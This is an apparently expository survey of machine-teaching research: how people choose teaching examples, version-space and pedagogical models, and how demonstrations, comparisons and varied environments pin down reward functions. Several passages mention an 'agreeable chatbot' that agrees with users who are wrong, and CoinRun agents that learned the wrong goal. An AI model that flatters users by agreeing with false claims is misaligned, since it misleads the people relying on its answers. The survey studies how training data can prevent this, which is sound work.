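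The study also shows how quickly difficulty measurements go out of date. Of 270 problems that were of medium difficulty at the start of an ordinary training run, only 56 still were at the end. In the version with a fixed order, measurements made before training predicted a 40% success rate on one batch of 500 problems, but the model was solving 56% by the time it reached them. The fixed order still came second. Updating the difficulty requires generating eight answers to a problem before deciding whether to train on it, and a lead of 0.7 points may not justify the extra computation.

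## How do people choose examples when they teach?

Machine-teaching theory predicts that someone teaching a threshold will start with examples right beside it, while an easy-to-hard curriculum predicts that they will start far away and work inwards. *How Do Humans Teach* (Khan, Zhu and Mutlu, 2011) compared these predictions with how people teach when nobody has told them how.

### Teaching a robot what it can pick up

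Researchers asked 31 people to teach a humanlike robot the concept "graspable", which covers any object that someone can pick up with one hand. Each participant first laid photo cards of everyday objects along a ruler, with a toothbrush fixed at one end and a building at the other, and wrote a label on the back of each card. The participant then left the room, supposedly so that the robot could study the layout. On returning, the participant held up cards one at a time and told the robot the label, using as few cards as seemed necessary. The robot only turned its gaze towards movement and did not learn, so that every participant had the same pupil.

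Nobody started near the boundary. Twenty people began with the object they had rated most graspable, six with the least graspable, and five with some other object. In interviews afterwards, most said they had wanted to start with clear examples. The average lesson used about eight cards, although two would have been enough for a learner that knew only an object's position on the ruler mattered.

Fourteen people started from both ends and moved inwards, fourteen went along the line from one end towards the other, and three showed only graspable objects. The division between the two large groups is rough, because it mostly depended on whether the first two cards had different labels. Those three were all among the 16 people who could speak freely to the robot, and they explained why each object was graspable. Khan and colleagues suggest that they thought their explanations made negative examples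 unnecessary. But with so few people, chance alone would put all three in that group about one time in eight.

### A defence of the extremes

Khan and colleagues argue that starting at the extremes is the best choice if the learner doesn't yet know which feature matters, even though it looks wasteful. A toothbrush and a building differ in size, but also in colour, material and price, and a robot might learn to use any of these instead.

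In one model of teaching, every object has several features with values between 0 and 1. Only one feature is relevant, and objects above 1/2 on it are positive. The learner attends to one feature at a time, so each candidate concept is a threshold on a single feature. The learner picks at random from the version space, which is the set of candidates consistent with the examples seen so far. The teacher shows a positive example with value a on the relevant feature and a negative one with value b, and ignores all the other features.

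After these two examples, the thresholds that survive on any feature are those between the two objects' values. On the relevant feature they fill an interval of length a − b. Let c be the total length of the surviving intervals on the irrelevant features. A concept based on an irrelevant feature is wrong half the time, while a threshold θ on the relevant feature is wrong only for objects between θ and 1/2. The learner's expected error is therefore

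$$R = \frac{(\tfrac12 - b)^2 + (a - \tfrac12)^2 + c}{2(a - b + c)}$$

Khan and colleagues prove that this is smallest when b = 1 − a and

$$a = \frac{\sqrt{c^2 + 2c} - c + 1}{2}$$

Two random values between 0 and 1 are 1/3 apart on average, so each irrelevant feature adds about 1/3 to c. With nine of them, c = 3, and a = (√15 − 3 + 1)/2 ≈ 0.94. The same calculation for other values gives:

| Irrelevant features | c | Best positive example | Expected error | Expected error if both examples are at the boundary |
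|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.50 | 0% | 0% |
| 9 | 3 | 0.94 | 43.6% | 50% |
| 99 | 33 | 0.99 | 49.3% | 50% |

Moving the two examples apart leaves more bad thresholds on the relevant feature consistent with them. A threshold of 0.9, for instance, misclassifies 40% of objects. But concepts based on irrelevant features misclassify 50%, so when most of the remaining concepts are of this kind, adding even a bad threshold on the relevant feature lowers the average error. Without irrelevant features, moving the examples apart only adds errors, so the best pair lies at the boundary.

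The last two columns also show that the first pair achieves little. With 99 irrelevant features, the best choice beats the boundary pair by less than one percentage point. Most of the progress comes later, because the examples rule out an irrelevant feature unless a single threshold on it happens to separate all the positive examples from all the negative ones. With five of each, the chance of that is 2 in 252. As c shrinks, the best examples move inwards. With 99 irrelevant features, the best positive example moves from 0.99 in the first pair to about 0.89 in the third and 0.66 in the fifth. The people who worked inwards from the extremes narrowed the gap in a broadly similar way, though Khan and colleagues did not know how many features to assume and drew curves for several numbers.

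The argument depends heavily on the learner attending to one feature at a time, which makes every concept based on the wrong feature no better than a coin flip. A learner that combined features could also consider concepts such as "mostly size, with a little colour", which are right more than half the time, so the formula would no longer apply. Khan and colleagues think the argument could be extended to such learners. They defend their assumption by arguing that people find concepts that combine features hard to learn, and so might not expect a robot to learn them. That is a reasonable guess about teachers, but neural networks routinely combine features, so the theorem is more useful for explaining human teaching than for deciding how to train a network.

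This result also depends on the teacher ignoring the irrelevant features. If the two objects matched on all of them, c would be 0 and the best pair would again lie at the boundary, which would make it a near miss. Nobody could have built such a pair from photographs of furniture and animals, but a developer who writes training conversations can build one.

People may also have started with clear cases because human pupils can learn better from them even when only one feature matters, as Patil and colleagues found with lines. Teachers used to human pupils might therefore avoid the boundary whether or not there are irrelevant features. Khan and colleagues' theory predicts that teachers will start at the boundary when there are no irrelevant features, but they left testing this for future work.

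### Teachers who reason about the learner

People do go to the boundary in a game where position is all that matters. Shafto, Goodman and Griffiths (2014), in *A rational account of pedagogical reasoning*, had people teach the location of a rectangle on a screen by marking points inside or outside it. They used the game to test a model in which the teacher chooses examples d for a concept h according to how strongly those examples would make the learner believe in h:

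$$P_{\text{teacher}}(d \mid h) \propto P_{\text{learner}}(h \mid d)^{\alpha}$$

When α is 0, the teacher picks at random among the examples that fit the concept, and when α is very large, the teacher picks only the best ones. Shafto and colleagues set α to 1, so the teacher is twice as likely to choose examples that produce twice as much belief in the right concept. The learner then works backwards with Bayes' rule, giving more weight to concepts for which a teacher would have been likely to choose these examples:

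$$P_{\text{learner}}(h \mid d) = \frac{P_{\text{teacher}}(d \mid h)\,P(h)}{\sum_{h'} P_{\text{teacher}}(d \mid h')\,P(h')}$$

A teacher who chooses examples to inform the learner is pedagogic, and a learner who takes this into account is pragmatic. The equations that describe the teacher and the learner depend on each other. One way to solve them is to start with a teacher who picks examples at random, work out what the learner would believe, then what a teacher would choose for that learner, and repeat until the answers stop changing.

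On a two-by-two board, the rectangle may be a single square, a row, a column or the whole board, which makes nine equally likely concepts. The teacher wants to convey the whole board and may label two squares. Two opposite corners fit only the whole board, so they would make the learner certain. Two neighbouring squares also fit a row or a column, so the learner would give the whole board a probability of only 1/2. Weighting the two pairs of opposite corners and the four neighbouring pairs by these probabilities gives a total of 2 × 1 + 4 × ½ = 4. The teacher therefore picks opposite corners half the time, compared with a third under random choice.

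Now suppose a learner who expects this sees the top two squares marked as inside. A teacher of the whole board would choose that pair 12.5% of the time, and a teacher of the top row would choose it 20% of the time. The learner's belief in "top row" rises from 50% to 0.2/(0.2 + 0.125), or about 62%. Further rounds strengthen both tendencies:

| Stage | Teacher of the whole board picks opposite corners | Learner shown the top two squares believes "top row" |
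|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 33% | 50% |
| One round of reasoning | 50% | 62% |
| Settled answer | 75% | 83% |

In the experiment, 18 people played the teacher on a larger board. When they placed two points, corners received 87% of the positive points after an adjustment for area, and the band nearest the rectangle's edge received 97% of the negative points. Learners who believed a teacher had chosen two positive points drew rectangles with those points in the corners, but learners who had picked the points themselves did not.

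Shafto and colleagues also tested the model on a category with a prototype. They gave 28 people a set of 27 lines, most of them of medium length, and asked them to choose three that would teach someone else what lengths to expect. Three lines picked at random would usually all be medium, but nearly half the teachers chose one short, one medium and one long, as the model predicted. Another 84 people then judged whether new lines belonged to the category. They accepted a narrower range of lengths if they thought a teacher had picked the examples than if they thought the examples were random.

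In the last experiment, thirty people saw how three events were causally connected and chose which two to trigger for a learner who could not see the connections. If two events each cause a third, for example, the model predicts that the teacher will trigger each cause in turn. Across three kinds of causal structure, people's choices correlated with the model's predictions at between 0.94 and 0.97.

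The model described learners less well than teachers. In the rectangle and causal games, people who had already played the teacher showed all seven effects the model predicts for learners, while people who had only learned showed four. Shafto and colleagues suggest that the reasoning the model describes is demanding, and that people who have taught can reuse what they worked out as teachers.

In the rectangle game, it was easy to see whether a point was inside. Teachers choose examples differently when cases near the boundary are hard to tell apart. In a 1997 experiment by Avrahami and colleagues, people taught categories of semicircles that varied in size and in the angle of a line, and they mostly chose positive examples away from the boundary. Shafto and colleagues' model reproduced this broad pattern once they added noise to the learner's perception. Teachers of "graspable" may also have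 avoided the boundary because cases near it were hard to tell apart, or they may have avoided it because of irrelevant features. Neither experiment separates the two explanations.

A more recent test found that people tend to arrange examples to be read from left to right, which the model leaves out. Ham, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching Recombinable Motifs Through Simple Examples*, asked 151 people to teach sets of three short bead patterns, using a single ten-bead necklace for each set. To teach the patterns 00, 100 and 101, where the digits stand for two colours, people tended to make the necklace 0010010100, in which the patterns follow one another from the left, while the model favoured 1000000101. Adding a left-to-right preference made the model fit the teachers better. The 295 learners recovered the most patterns from necklaces made by people, fewer from the model's, and the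 fewest from random valid ones, although they averaged only about one pattern out of three. Human teachers seem to rely on knowing how people read, which is little help to a learner that reads differently.

### Clusters of near variants

When people teach concepts more complicated than a rectangle, they invent near misses without being taught to. In *Pedagogical learning*, Ouyang and Frank (2017) had 39 online workers teach four text patterns, such as "exactly five digits" and "begins and ends with a square bracket". The workers wrote as many strings as they liked and marked whether each one fit the pattern.

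Many teachers wrote a positive example and then edited it slightly to make a negative one, such as 12345 followed by 1234. When Ouyang and Frank grouped strings that were within two edits of each other, they found an average of 3.27 groups per teacher and pattern, fewer than the 5 or so expected by chance. Teachers usually kept the strings in a group together in the sequence, and 102 of 130 groups began with a positive example. Winston taught his program about arches in a similar way. In the rectangle game, by contrast, people put negative points near the edge but not especially near the positive points.

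The teachers in Khan and colleagues' study may have shown no such pattern partly because they had to choose from a fixed set of cards. Ouyang and Frank suspect that people teach differently when they can only select or modify existing examples.

Ouyang and Frank built two learners to test whether a program could learn better by assuming that a teacher wrote the strings. The ordinary learner treats the strings as random and prefers short patterns. The pragmatic learner assumes that a teacher wrote them to help the ordinary learner. Suppose the teacher has in mind strings that begin and end with a bracket, and marks "dog" in brackets as positive and plain "dog" as negative. Three patterns fit these examples: an opening bracket, a closing bracket, or both. The ordinary learner favors one of the two shorter patterns. The pragmatic learner gives "both" more weight, because a teacher of "begins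 with a bracket" would probably have left out the closing one.

In one of the most favourable settings, the pragmatic learner scored 0.8 and the ordinary learner 0.25. But each learner had only three candidate patterns, and 0.25 is worse than guessing. The pragmatic learner also lost its advantage at α = 1, the value Shafto and colleagues used. It didn't look for clusters as such, so the experiment measures the benefit of assuming a helpful teacher rather than that of the clusters.

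The workers mislabelled 6.6% of their strings, and Ouyang and Frank suspect that such errors could especially harm a learner that treats every example as helpful.

### How far untrained teachers fall short

None of these experiments shows how close people come to the smallest possible teaching set. Shafto and colleagues, for instance, fixed the number of examples in advance. *Eliciting good teaching from humans for machine learners* (Cakmak and Thomaz, 2014) compared people's teaching sets with the smallest possible ones for conjunctions, using cartoon faces. An "angry face" had raised outer eyebrows and a downturned mouth, and the other 6 or 14 features were irrelevant. The learner was a simulated robot that kept a version space and classified a face only when all the rules remaining in it agreed.

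The best method is the one from the refund table: two varied positive examples, then a near miss for each relevant feature. For an angry face, that makes four examples. Cakmak and Thomaz left 80 people to teach as they liked and gave another 80 these steps in plain language:

| Result | No guidance | Step-by-step guidance |
|---|---|---|
| Examples identified the concept | 17 of 80 | 41 of 80 |
| Teacher used a smallest possible set | 1 of 80 | 17 of 80 |
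| Robot's accuracy after the minimum number of examples | 39% | 82% |

When asked about their strategy, eighteen of the unguided teachers described part of the best method, and sixteen mentioned testing the robot as they taught. A common weakness was changing the irrelevant features one at a time instead of all at once. This lengthens the lesson unnecessarily for a program that compares every feature, though Cakmak and Thomaz point out that it makes sense with a human pupil, who might lose track of several changes.

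Even with guidance, nearly half of the teachers chose examples that did not identify the concept. Of the 80 who received guidance, 57 reported no problems, but only 17 followed it perfectly, so at least 40 made mistakes without noticing. They usually got the two positive examples right but failed on the near misses, because these required remembering the original face and which features they had already changed.

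The learner could take over that part. Cakmak and Thomaz (2011), in *Mixed-Initiative Active Learning*, had already proposed that teacher and learner share the choice of examples. For conjunctions, the teacher would supply the two varied positive examples, and the learner would then ask about the features they share, one at a time. This takes no more examples than the best teacher needs. With six features, seven well-chosen examples are enough for any conjunction, while a learner needs 96 random ones to have a 95% chance of learning a rule that is wrong at most 10% of the time.

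The step-by-step method works only for conjunctions, so the 2014 experiments also tested looser advice, which was to make the positive examples as varied as possible and the negative ones almost positive. With the faces, this advice helped less than the exact steps, partly because people did not know how many examples to give. It was more useful for tasks with no known efficient way to find the best set of examples. In one, people drew shapes with a mouse to teach a program the Greek letter alpha, and those who received the advice produced a more accurate program. In another, people chose photographs to teach a program to recognise polar bears. The advice raised accuracy after the first five examples, but both groups' programs ended up close to perfect.

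Both programs were nearest-neighbour classifiers, which store every example and give a new case the label of the most similar one. Unlike the people who sorted lines, they don't confuse examples in memory, so borderline cases are safe for them. Cakmak and Thomaz stress that guidance has to be specific to the learner. Teachers can reuse guidance written for one kind of learner when they teach it other concepts of the same kind.

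### When teacher and learner see different similarities

In the polar-bear task, people who had been advised to pick borderline examples often chose one particular panda as a negative example. To a person, a panda looks similar to a polar bear, but the program compared only colours, so a wolf or a seal in the snow was closer to the borderline. Cakmak and Thomaz had told the teachers that the robot used colour, and many picked animals in snowy scenes, but their own sense of similarity still influenced their choices.

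In *Representational Alignment Supports Effective Teaching*, Sucholutsky, Collins and colleagues (2024) studied how much this kind of mismatch matters. They arranged the same items on two grids, one for the teacher and one for the student, with similar items close together, and then swapped items so that the grids disagreed. Representational alignment is their measure of how closely the grids match. The teacher, a program, finds the item nearest the centre of each category on its own grid and reveals that item's label. The student then labels the remaining items. In the simulations, it did this by copying the label of the nearest revealed item.

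An item that the teacher chooses as a prototype, because it is central on the teacher's grid, may lie at the edge of its category on the student's grid, or among the members of another category. The label is correct, but the student then extends it to the wrong neighbours.

Sucholutsky and colleagues then had such programs teach 480 people, with either plain grids or pictures of stick-figure dinosaurs. People generally learned more from better-aligned teachers. A teacher with an error rate of 40% and an alignment of 0.8 did about as well as one with no errors and an alignment of 0.3.

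The researchers varied the error rate only when they analysed the data, so this comparison is less direct than it sounds. The pattern was also less clear when each column of the grid was a category, because many people seemed not to expect that layout and did not simply copy the nearest label. A position on a grid is also a simplified substitute for how somebody thinks about an item, since the experiment controlled only what people saw.

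A teacher who knows the student's grid can choose examples to suit it, but this becomes harder with more students. In simulations where each student had a different grid, average accuracy was high for a class of one, fell quickly as the class grew, and then levelled off. A developer who writes one dataset for several models may face a similar problem, but can't see any of the grids.

Such a mismatch could help explain why corrections about capital cities did not fix the agreeable chatbot. Correcting a user about the capital of France looks to a developer much like correcting a user about a greatest common divisor, but the two may not have been similar for the model.

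## Which examples pin down a reward function?

A reward learner infers what people want from demonstrations, ratings or comparisons. Unlike a learner that only sorts cases into categories, it has to learn how much each feature matters. Examples still work by ruling out candidates, but each candidate is a set of weights on those features.

### How a preference limits the weights

Suppose a household robot has to choose a route to the kitchen, and its reward for a route is a weighted sum of two features:

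$$R = w_1 \times \text{steps} + w_2 \times \text{rug squares crossed}$$

The robot doesn't know the weights, or even whether steps and rugs are good or bad. If the owner prefers route A to route B, then A's reward must be at least as high as B's, which means that

$$w \cdot \big(\Phi(A) - \Phi(B)\big) \geq 0$$

where w is the pair of weights and Φ lists a route's total for each feature. On a plane with w₁ on one axis and w₂ on the other, each preference draws a straight line through the origin and rules out everything on one side of it. Doubling both weights changes no preference, so only the direction from the origin matters. The robot therefore starts with 360 degrees of candidates:

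| The owner prefers | to | so | Directions left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 steps, no rug | 6 steps, no rug | w₁ ≤ 0 | 180° |
| 6 steps, no rug | 4 steps, 1 rug square | w₂ ≤ 2w₁ | 26.6° |
| 4 steps, 1 rug square | 8 steps, no rug | w₂ ≥ 4w₁ | 12.5° |
| 5 steps, no rug | 5 steps, 1 rug square | w₂ ≤ 0 | 12.5° |

The first three comparisons show that steps are bad and that a rug square is as bad as two to four steps. The fourth adds no information, because rugs are bad under all the weights consistent with the first three.

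The two routes in the fourth comparison differ only in the rug, so one is a near miss for the other. A pair like this can show whether a feature is good or bad, but not how much it matters. To show that, the owner has to compare routes that trade one feature against the other. A good next comparison would be between a route with one more rug square and a route with three more steps, because the remaining candidate reward functions rank these routes differently.

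As in concept learning, one wrong answer could permanently rule out the right reward function. The Bradley–Terry model reduces this risk, because a judgement only makes the weights that conflict with it less likely.

### Choosing a few demonstrations

A demonstration contains many comparisons, because at each step the demonstrator chooses one action over the others. Each rejected action limits what the weights can be, just as a rejected route does. Inferring a reward from demonstrations is called inverse reinforcement learning.

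Many different rewards can explain the same behaviour, so a teacher can't usually hope to convey the exact weights. The behavioural equivalence class of a policy (a rule for what to do in every situation) is the set of all rewards under which that policy is optimal:

$$\text{BEC}(\pi) = \{\,w : \pi \text{ is optimal for the reward } w \cdot \phi(s)\,\}$$

where φ(s) lists the features of situation s. As Brown and Niekum (2018), in *Machine Teaching for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, point out, a learner that finds any reward in this class will do as well as the teacher in that environment, unless the reward it finds is the same everywhere.

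Their example is a grid of two rows and three columns, with an exit in the top left corner and a grey cell beside it. The other cells are white. From the top right corner, the best policy takes the long way round to avoid the grey cell. Each step of delay multiplies a reward by 0.9, so the long way is better only if

$$w_{\text{grey}} \leq (1 + 0.9^2 + 0.9^3)\,w_{\text{white}} = 2.539\,w_{\text{white}}$$

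This condition and w_white ≤ 0 define the whole class. A demonstration that starts in the top right corner shows both conditions. A demonstration of the same policy from a different cell shows only that neither colour is good and that grey is no better than white.

Brown and Niekum's method first works out all the limits that define the class and removes the redundant ones. It then lists the limits that each possible demonstration would teach, and repeatedly picks the demonstration that covers the most remaining limits. This is the greedy approach to set cover that Goldman and Kearns described for ordinary concepts. *Optimally Teaching a Linear Behavior Cloning Agent* (2023) shows that, for a learner that copies behaviour without inferring a reward, finding the smallest teaching set is as hard as set cover.

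Brown and Niekum tested the method on 20 random grids with 81 cells and eight features, where each demonstration was a single action:

| How the demonstrations were chosen | Average number | Cells where the learner then acted wrongly |
|---|---|---|
| Set cover | 17.2 | 0.7% |
| Set cover, with redundant limits kept | 66.7 | 0.6% |
| At random | 17.7 | 10.1% |
| By shrinking the volume of candidate weights | 8.5 | 18.6% |

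The volume method, by Cakmak and Lopes, stopped too early. If a teacher demonstrates two equally good actions in the same cell, the remaining weights must lie on a flat surface. That surface has zero volume, so the method stops, even if the surface contains many different rewards.

These methods choose all the demonstrations in advance. *Interactive Teaching Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Kamalaruban, Devidze and colleagues, 2019) studies a teacher that picks each demonstration after observing the learner's current behavior. In a simulated driving task, the learner progressed much faster than with random demonstrations, even when the teacher had only limited information about the learner.

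### Demonstrations, comparisons, corrections and stops

People can also correct a robot's route or press an emergency stop. Larian, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning*, make all of these comparable by treating them as preferences between routes. A correction means the person prefers the corrected route to the robot's own, and a stop means the person would rather the robot stay where it is than carry on.

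The team measured how much each kind of feedback narrowed the candidate weights in one small grid with two features. With five queries of each kind, demonstrations narrowed them most, followed by comparisons, corrections and stops. A single demonstration left only a thin wedge of candidate weights, because it limits the weights at every step, while a single comparison, correction or stop limits them only once. Comparisons nearly caught up after 15 to 20 queries. Corrections and stops levelled off much earlier because they kept giving similar information.

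With unlimited feedback, comparisons narrow down the reward function's weights the most, as Larian and colleagues prove for all but degenerate environments. Demonstrations show which route is best from each starting point, but comparisons can also rank two bad routes, or routes with different starting points. This extra information doesn't change which behaviour is best in the teaching environment, but it can matter elsewhere. If a new wall blocks the best route, for example, the robot needs a ranking of the other routes to choose the least bad one.

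The five-query result also doesn't adjust for the time each query takes. A person usually takes longer to demonstrate a route than to choose between two, so comparisons may do better for the same amount of human time.

### What one environment cannot reveal

Suppose a rug lies across the kitchen doorway, and every route crosses exactly one square of it. Any two routes then differ only in number of steps, so the robot can't learn anything about w₂ from the owner's preferences. Even if the owner ranked every route in the house, the robot wouldn't know whether to avoid rugs in a house where it could go around them.

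Larian and colleagues prove a general version of this. If routes in a second environment can differ in a way that routes in the first never do, then some wrong reward fits all possible feedback from the first environment but conflicts with feedback from the second. The CoinRun agents had this problem because reaching the coin and reaching the end always went together in their training levels.

The team also mapped the rewards that fit perfect demonstrations in 200 small random grids. Some grids left only a thin wedge of possible weights, while others, typically those with more grey cells, left a large region. The team used only demonstrations of the best behaviour in this survey, so adding comparisons might have narrowed some of the large regions without changing the grids.

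The idea of solving the problem with new environments goes back to *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin and Singh, 2016). The paper separates ambiguity that doesn't matter, such as whether rewards are in dollars or cents, from ambiguity that another environment could remove. In its example, an agent always takes the shortest path to a square x. It may value only x, or also a square y on the way. Moving the walls reveals that y has value too. In another layout, where x is at least 11 steps away and y at most 4, the agent goes to y, which shows roughly how the two values compare.

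An experimenter who could design any environment would need relatively few to pin down an agent's reward function. Amin and Singh's procedure first has the agent choose between pairs of squares, many pairs at a time, to find the best and worst squares. The agent then chooses between each remaining square and a gamble between the best and the worst, and each choice halves the range of possible odds. For 100 squares and an accuracy of 0.01, this takes about 21 environments, provided the experimenter can see what the agent would do in every square.

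### Choosing environments first and feedback second

Larian and colleagues' teaching method extends set cover to many environments. It lists every limit on the weights that any feedback in any training environment could provide. It then picks environments one at a time, always taking the one that adds the most limits not yet covered, until the chosen environments cover the full list. Finally, it picks pieces of feedback within those environments in the same way.

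The team tested this on 50 grids of 36 cells and on 50 layouts of a game in which the robot must reach a goal without touching lava. They held back 10 of each 50 for testing and repeated everything ten times. For comparison, they also picked feedback uniformly at random across environments, using the same number of queries.

In the held-back grids, rewards taught by the new method led to the best possible behaviour with every kind of feedback. In the lava game they came close to it, although one set of results still showed an average loss of 0.188 with stops, against zero with the other three kinds. Random selection did worse throughout. The new method covered every limit on the list, which it does by design, while random selection covered only a small fraction. It also used slightly fewer environments:

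| Feedback | Grids, new method | Grids, random | Lava, new method | Lava, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations | 4.3 | 5.2 | 5.5 | 7.1 |
| Corrections | 6.9 | 7.7 | 6.9 | 7.0 |
| Comparisons | 6.3 | 7.2 | 7.5 | 7.9 |
| Stops | 5.8 | 6.9 | 12.0 | 15.0 |

Since the numbers of environments are so similar, the advantage must come mainly from which environments and feedback the method picked. The experiment can't separate their effects, because no version chose one carefully and the other at random.

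In the lava game, random stops taught more than random comparisons, an exception to the usual ranking. Simulated people pressed stop just before the robot entered the lava, which had by far the largest weight in the reward function, while two random routes rarely differed in whether they touched lava.

### When nobody knows the true reward

Larian and colleagues' teacher needs to know the true reward to work out which feedback is informative, but a learner can choose its own environments without knowing it. *Environment Design for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Kleine Buening, Villin and Dimitrakakis, 2022) describes a learner that looks for the environment where its current estimate of the reward is likely to perform worst, and asks for a demonstration there. One test used a maze with lava and three goals, where the demonstrator always walks to the nearest goal. In a fixed maze, the learner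 discovers only that goal. When it could move the obstacles, it found all three goals and most of the lava after three mazes, while three random mazes were not enough.

Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026), in *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, ask instead for demonstrations in the environment expected to add the most information about the reward. They tested several ways of choosing among ten environments, collected 100 demonstrations with each, and measured the worst loss in 1,000 new environments (multiplied by 100):

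| Choice of environment | Evenly varied set | Unevenly varied set |
|---|---|---|
| One environment throughout | 18.2 | 24.4 |
| Each in turn | 3.2 | 19.6 |
| Where the current estimate should do worst | 3.3 | 16.5 |
| Where the most information is expected | 2.9 | 12.6 |

When all the environments differed from each other by similar amounts, nearly all the benefit came from using more than one. Careful selection mattered more when some environments were much alike and others were unusual. When all ten revealed the same information, careful selection made no difference. On a set of 100 mazes, the learner did as well with 20 chosen demonstrations as with 100 spread evenly. Villin and colleagues also prove that if none of the available environments reveals some part of the reward, more demonstrations in them can't reveal it either.

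Their learner often chose mazes in which no goal could be reached. The simulated demonstrator then wandered evenly among the reachable squares, which showed that those squares were all equally good. Kleine Buening and colleagues consider such mazes useless. A human demonstrator might give up, so this inference probably depends on the demonstrator being simulated.

### Beyond weighted sums of known features

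All the demonstrators and judges in these experiments were programs, and most of the tasks were small grids in which the reward was a weighted sum of features that the learner already knew. In *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types*, Metz, Geiszl and colleagues (2025) instead trained neural networks on six kinds of simulated feedback in ten environments, including walking robots and motorway driving. Descriptions of which situations are good generally did best, but demonstrations did better in a swimming task. Larian and colleagues' ranking of feedback may therefore not hold for other learners and tasks.

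The case for varying the environment has held up better. Kleine Buening and colleagues also tested their approach on four continuous control tasks, with rewards that were not limited to weighted sums. Each learner saw 50 demonstrations. On a scale where random behaviour scores 0 and the expert 100, the scores in new environments were:

| Task | Chosen environments | Random environments | One environment |
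|---|---|---|---|
| Maze | 71 | 53 | 52 |
| Hopper | 52 | 56 | 34 |
| HalfCheetah | 35 | 40 | 16 |
| Swimmer | 69 | 53 | 44 |

Using several environments worked better than using one in all four tasks, though in the maze, several randomly chosen environments were only slightly better than one. Choosing environments carefully worked better than choosing them at random in two of the four tasks.

For a chatbot, the prompt is the nearest thing to an environment. Suppose the reward for an answer is a weight w_t if the answer is true, plus a weight w_a if it agrees with the user. When the user is right, a good answer is true and agrees with the user, and a bad one does neither. The developer's preference for the good answer then shows only that w_t + w_a ≥ 0, which a reward for agreement alone also satisfies. When the user is wrong, the developer prefers a true answer that disagrees with the user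 to a false one that agrees, which shows that w_t ≥ w_a. The developer therefore has to vary the prompts as well as the answers.

In this simple model, an example with a mistaken user would be enough, whatever the subject. But corrections about capital cities did not fix the agreeable chatbot, perhaps because it treated agreement about geography and agreement about arithmetic as separate features. A developer who doesn't know which features a model uses can't list the limits that a set of prompts needs to cover.

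## Do people's demonstrations help or mislead a reward learner?

The demonstrators in the reward-learning experiments so far were programs that simply did the task well. People behave differently when they know somebody is learning from them. A cook washes their hands after touching raw chicken, but when teaching a beginner, they also make sure the beginner notices. Reward learners are usually designed as if the demonstrator were only doing the task, so they may infer the wrong reward from someone who is trying to teach them.

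### Showing a task instead of doing it

*Showing versus Doing* (Ho, Littman and colleagues, 2016) measured the difference with a grid of coloured tiles. Reaching the yellow tile earned ten points and ended the round. White tiles were always safe. Orange, purple and cyan tiles could each be safe or dangerous, which made 2³ = 8 possible reward functions. A player who stepped on a dangerous tile lost two points.

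The analysis covered 58 people in two groups. Everyone knew which colours were safe and earned points for their own routes. One group also knew that another person would watch them and then play on a different grid, and that the observer's points would be added to their own bonus.

People who were only doing the task took efficient routes. Those who were teaching made detours over safe coloured tiles, stayed on them when white tiles were available, and went back and forth between safe colours. They revisited tiles 1.38 times on average, compared with 0.10 times for the other group, and spread their visits over more colours. The two groups earned about the same number of points because detours over safe tiles carried no penalty.

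These detours can inform even a learner that doesn't assume the person is teaching. Suppose two routes are equally long, and one of them crosses an orange tile. If people choose between routes as the Bradley–Terry model assumes, they cross the orange tile half the time when it is safe, and about 12% of the time when crossing it loses two points. After seeing one crossing, a learner that started at 50% assigns a probability of 0.5/(0.5 + 0.12), or about 81%, to orange being safe. If the person goes back and chooses the orange route again, this rises to about 95%. If the person instead takes the white route the first time, as an efficient person might, the probability falls from 50% to 36%, even if orange is safe.

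Ho and colleagues gave both groups' routes to an existing inverse reinforcement learning program, which assumes that the demonstrator is only doing the task. Overall, the program recovered the true reward function better from the routes of the people who were teaching.

The researchers had restricted the program so that no colour could be worth more than zero. Without this restriction, if somebody kept returning to an orange tile, the program might well have inferred instead that orange tiles earn points. A robot with that reward function would be rewarded for lingering on them. So the experiment shows that teaching can help a standard reward learner, but perhaps only if researchers rule out some explanations in advance.

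A learner that copies demonstrations without inferring a reward copies the detours too. For example, if the writer of a chatbot's training demonstrations makes every correction unusually blunt so that the lesson is clear, the chatbot becomes more likely to give blunt corrections.

In another experiment, 59 people walked to one of three goals on a grid. An observer could tell which goal it was once a person reached it, but people who were teaching still tended to choose a route that revealed it early. For two of the goals, they chose such a route in an average of 1.82 of the three trials per goal, compared with 1.05 for people who were just doing the task. Ho and colleagues' model, which applies Shafto and colleagues' account of teaching to routes, predicted this difference. People who were teaching also swerved more on the way to the third goal, which the model did not predict.

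### Should a robot assume that it is being taught?

If people adjust their demonstrations to teach, a robot could take that into account. Milli and Dragan (2019), in *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, ask what happens if the robot is wrong about this. A literal human just does the task, and a pedagogic human chooses demonstrations that would inform a literal robot. A literal robot assumes a literal human, and a pragmatic robot assumes a pedagogic one. (Milli and Dragan call the latter a pedagogic robot.)

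In one example, walking on the pavement is known to be allowed, and a robot must learn whether walking on the grass is allowed too. If it is, the literal human uses grass and pavement equally often, while the pedagogic human always walks on the grass to show that it is allowed. If grass is forbidden, both humans stay on the pavement.

Suppose the robot starts with a 50% belief that grass is allowed, then sees the human on the pavement. The literal robot's belief falls to 1/3, because it assumes the human would be there half the time if grass is allowed and always if it is forbidden. The pragmatic robot's belief falls to zero, because it assumes the human is teaching and would have used the grass if it were allowed. If the human was not teaching, the pragmatic robot has become certain on weak evidence.

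To see what each pairing is worth, imagine that the robot can later take a shortcut across the grass. The shortcut earns 3 points if grass is allowed and loses 1 point if it is not, and staying on the pavement earns nothing. A literal robot that has seen the human on the pavement still takes the shortcut, because 3 × 1/3 − 1 × 2/3 is greater than zero. A pragmatic robot does not. The average scores are:

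| | Literal robot | Pragmatic robot |
|---|---|---|
| Pedagogic human | 1 | 1.5 |
| Literal human | 1 | 0.75 |

The pragmatic robot does best with a pedagogic human, because it then always learns the truth. With a literal human, it misses half of the good shortcuts.

Milli and Dragan prove that the four pairings have the same ranking in any game where human and robot share a payoff U:

$$U(H_P, R_P) \ge U(H_P, R_L) \ge U(H_L, R_L) \ge U(H_L, R_P)$$

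Here H_P is the pedagogic human, H_L the literal human, R_P the pragmatic robot and R_L the literal robot. The proof needs only the definitions. The pragmatic robot is the best response to the pedagogic human, so no other robot can do better with that human. With a literal robot, the pedagogic human does at least as well as the literal human, since that is the purpose of being pedagogic. The literal robot is the best response to the literal human, so the pragmatic robot cannot do better with that human.

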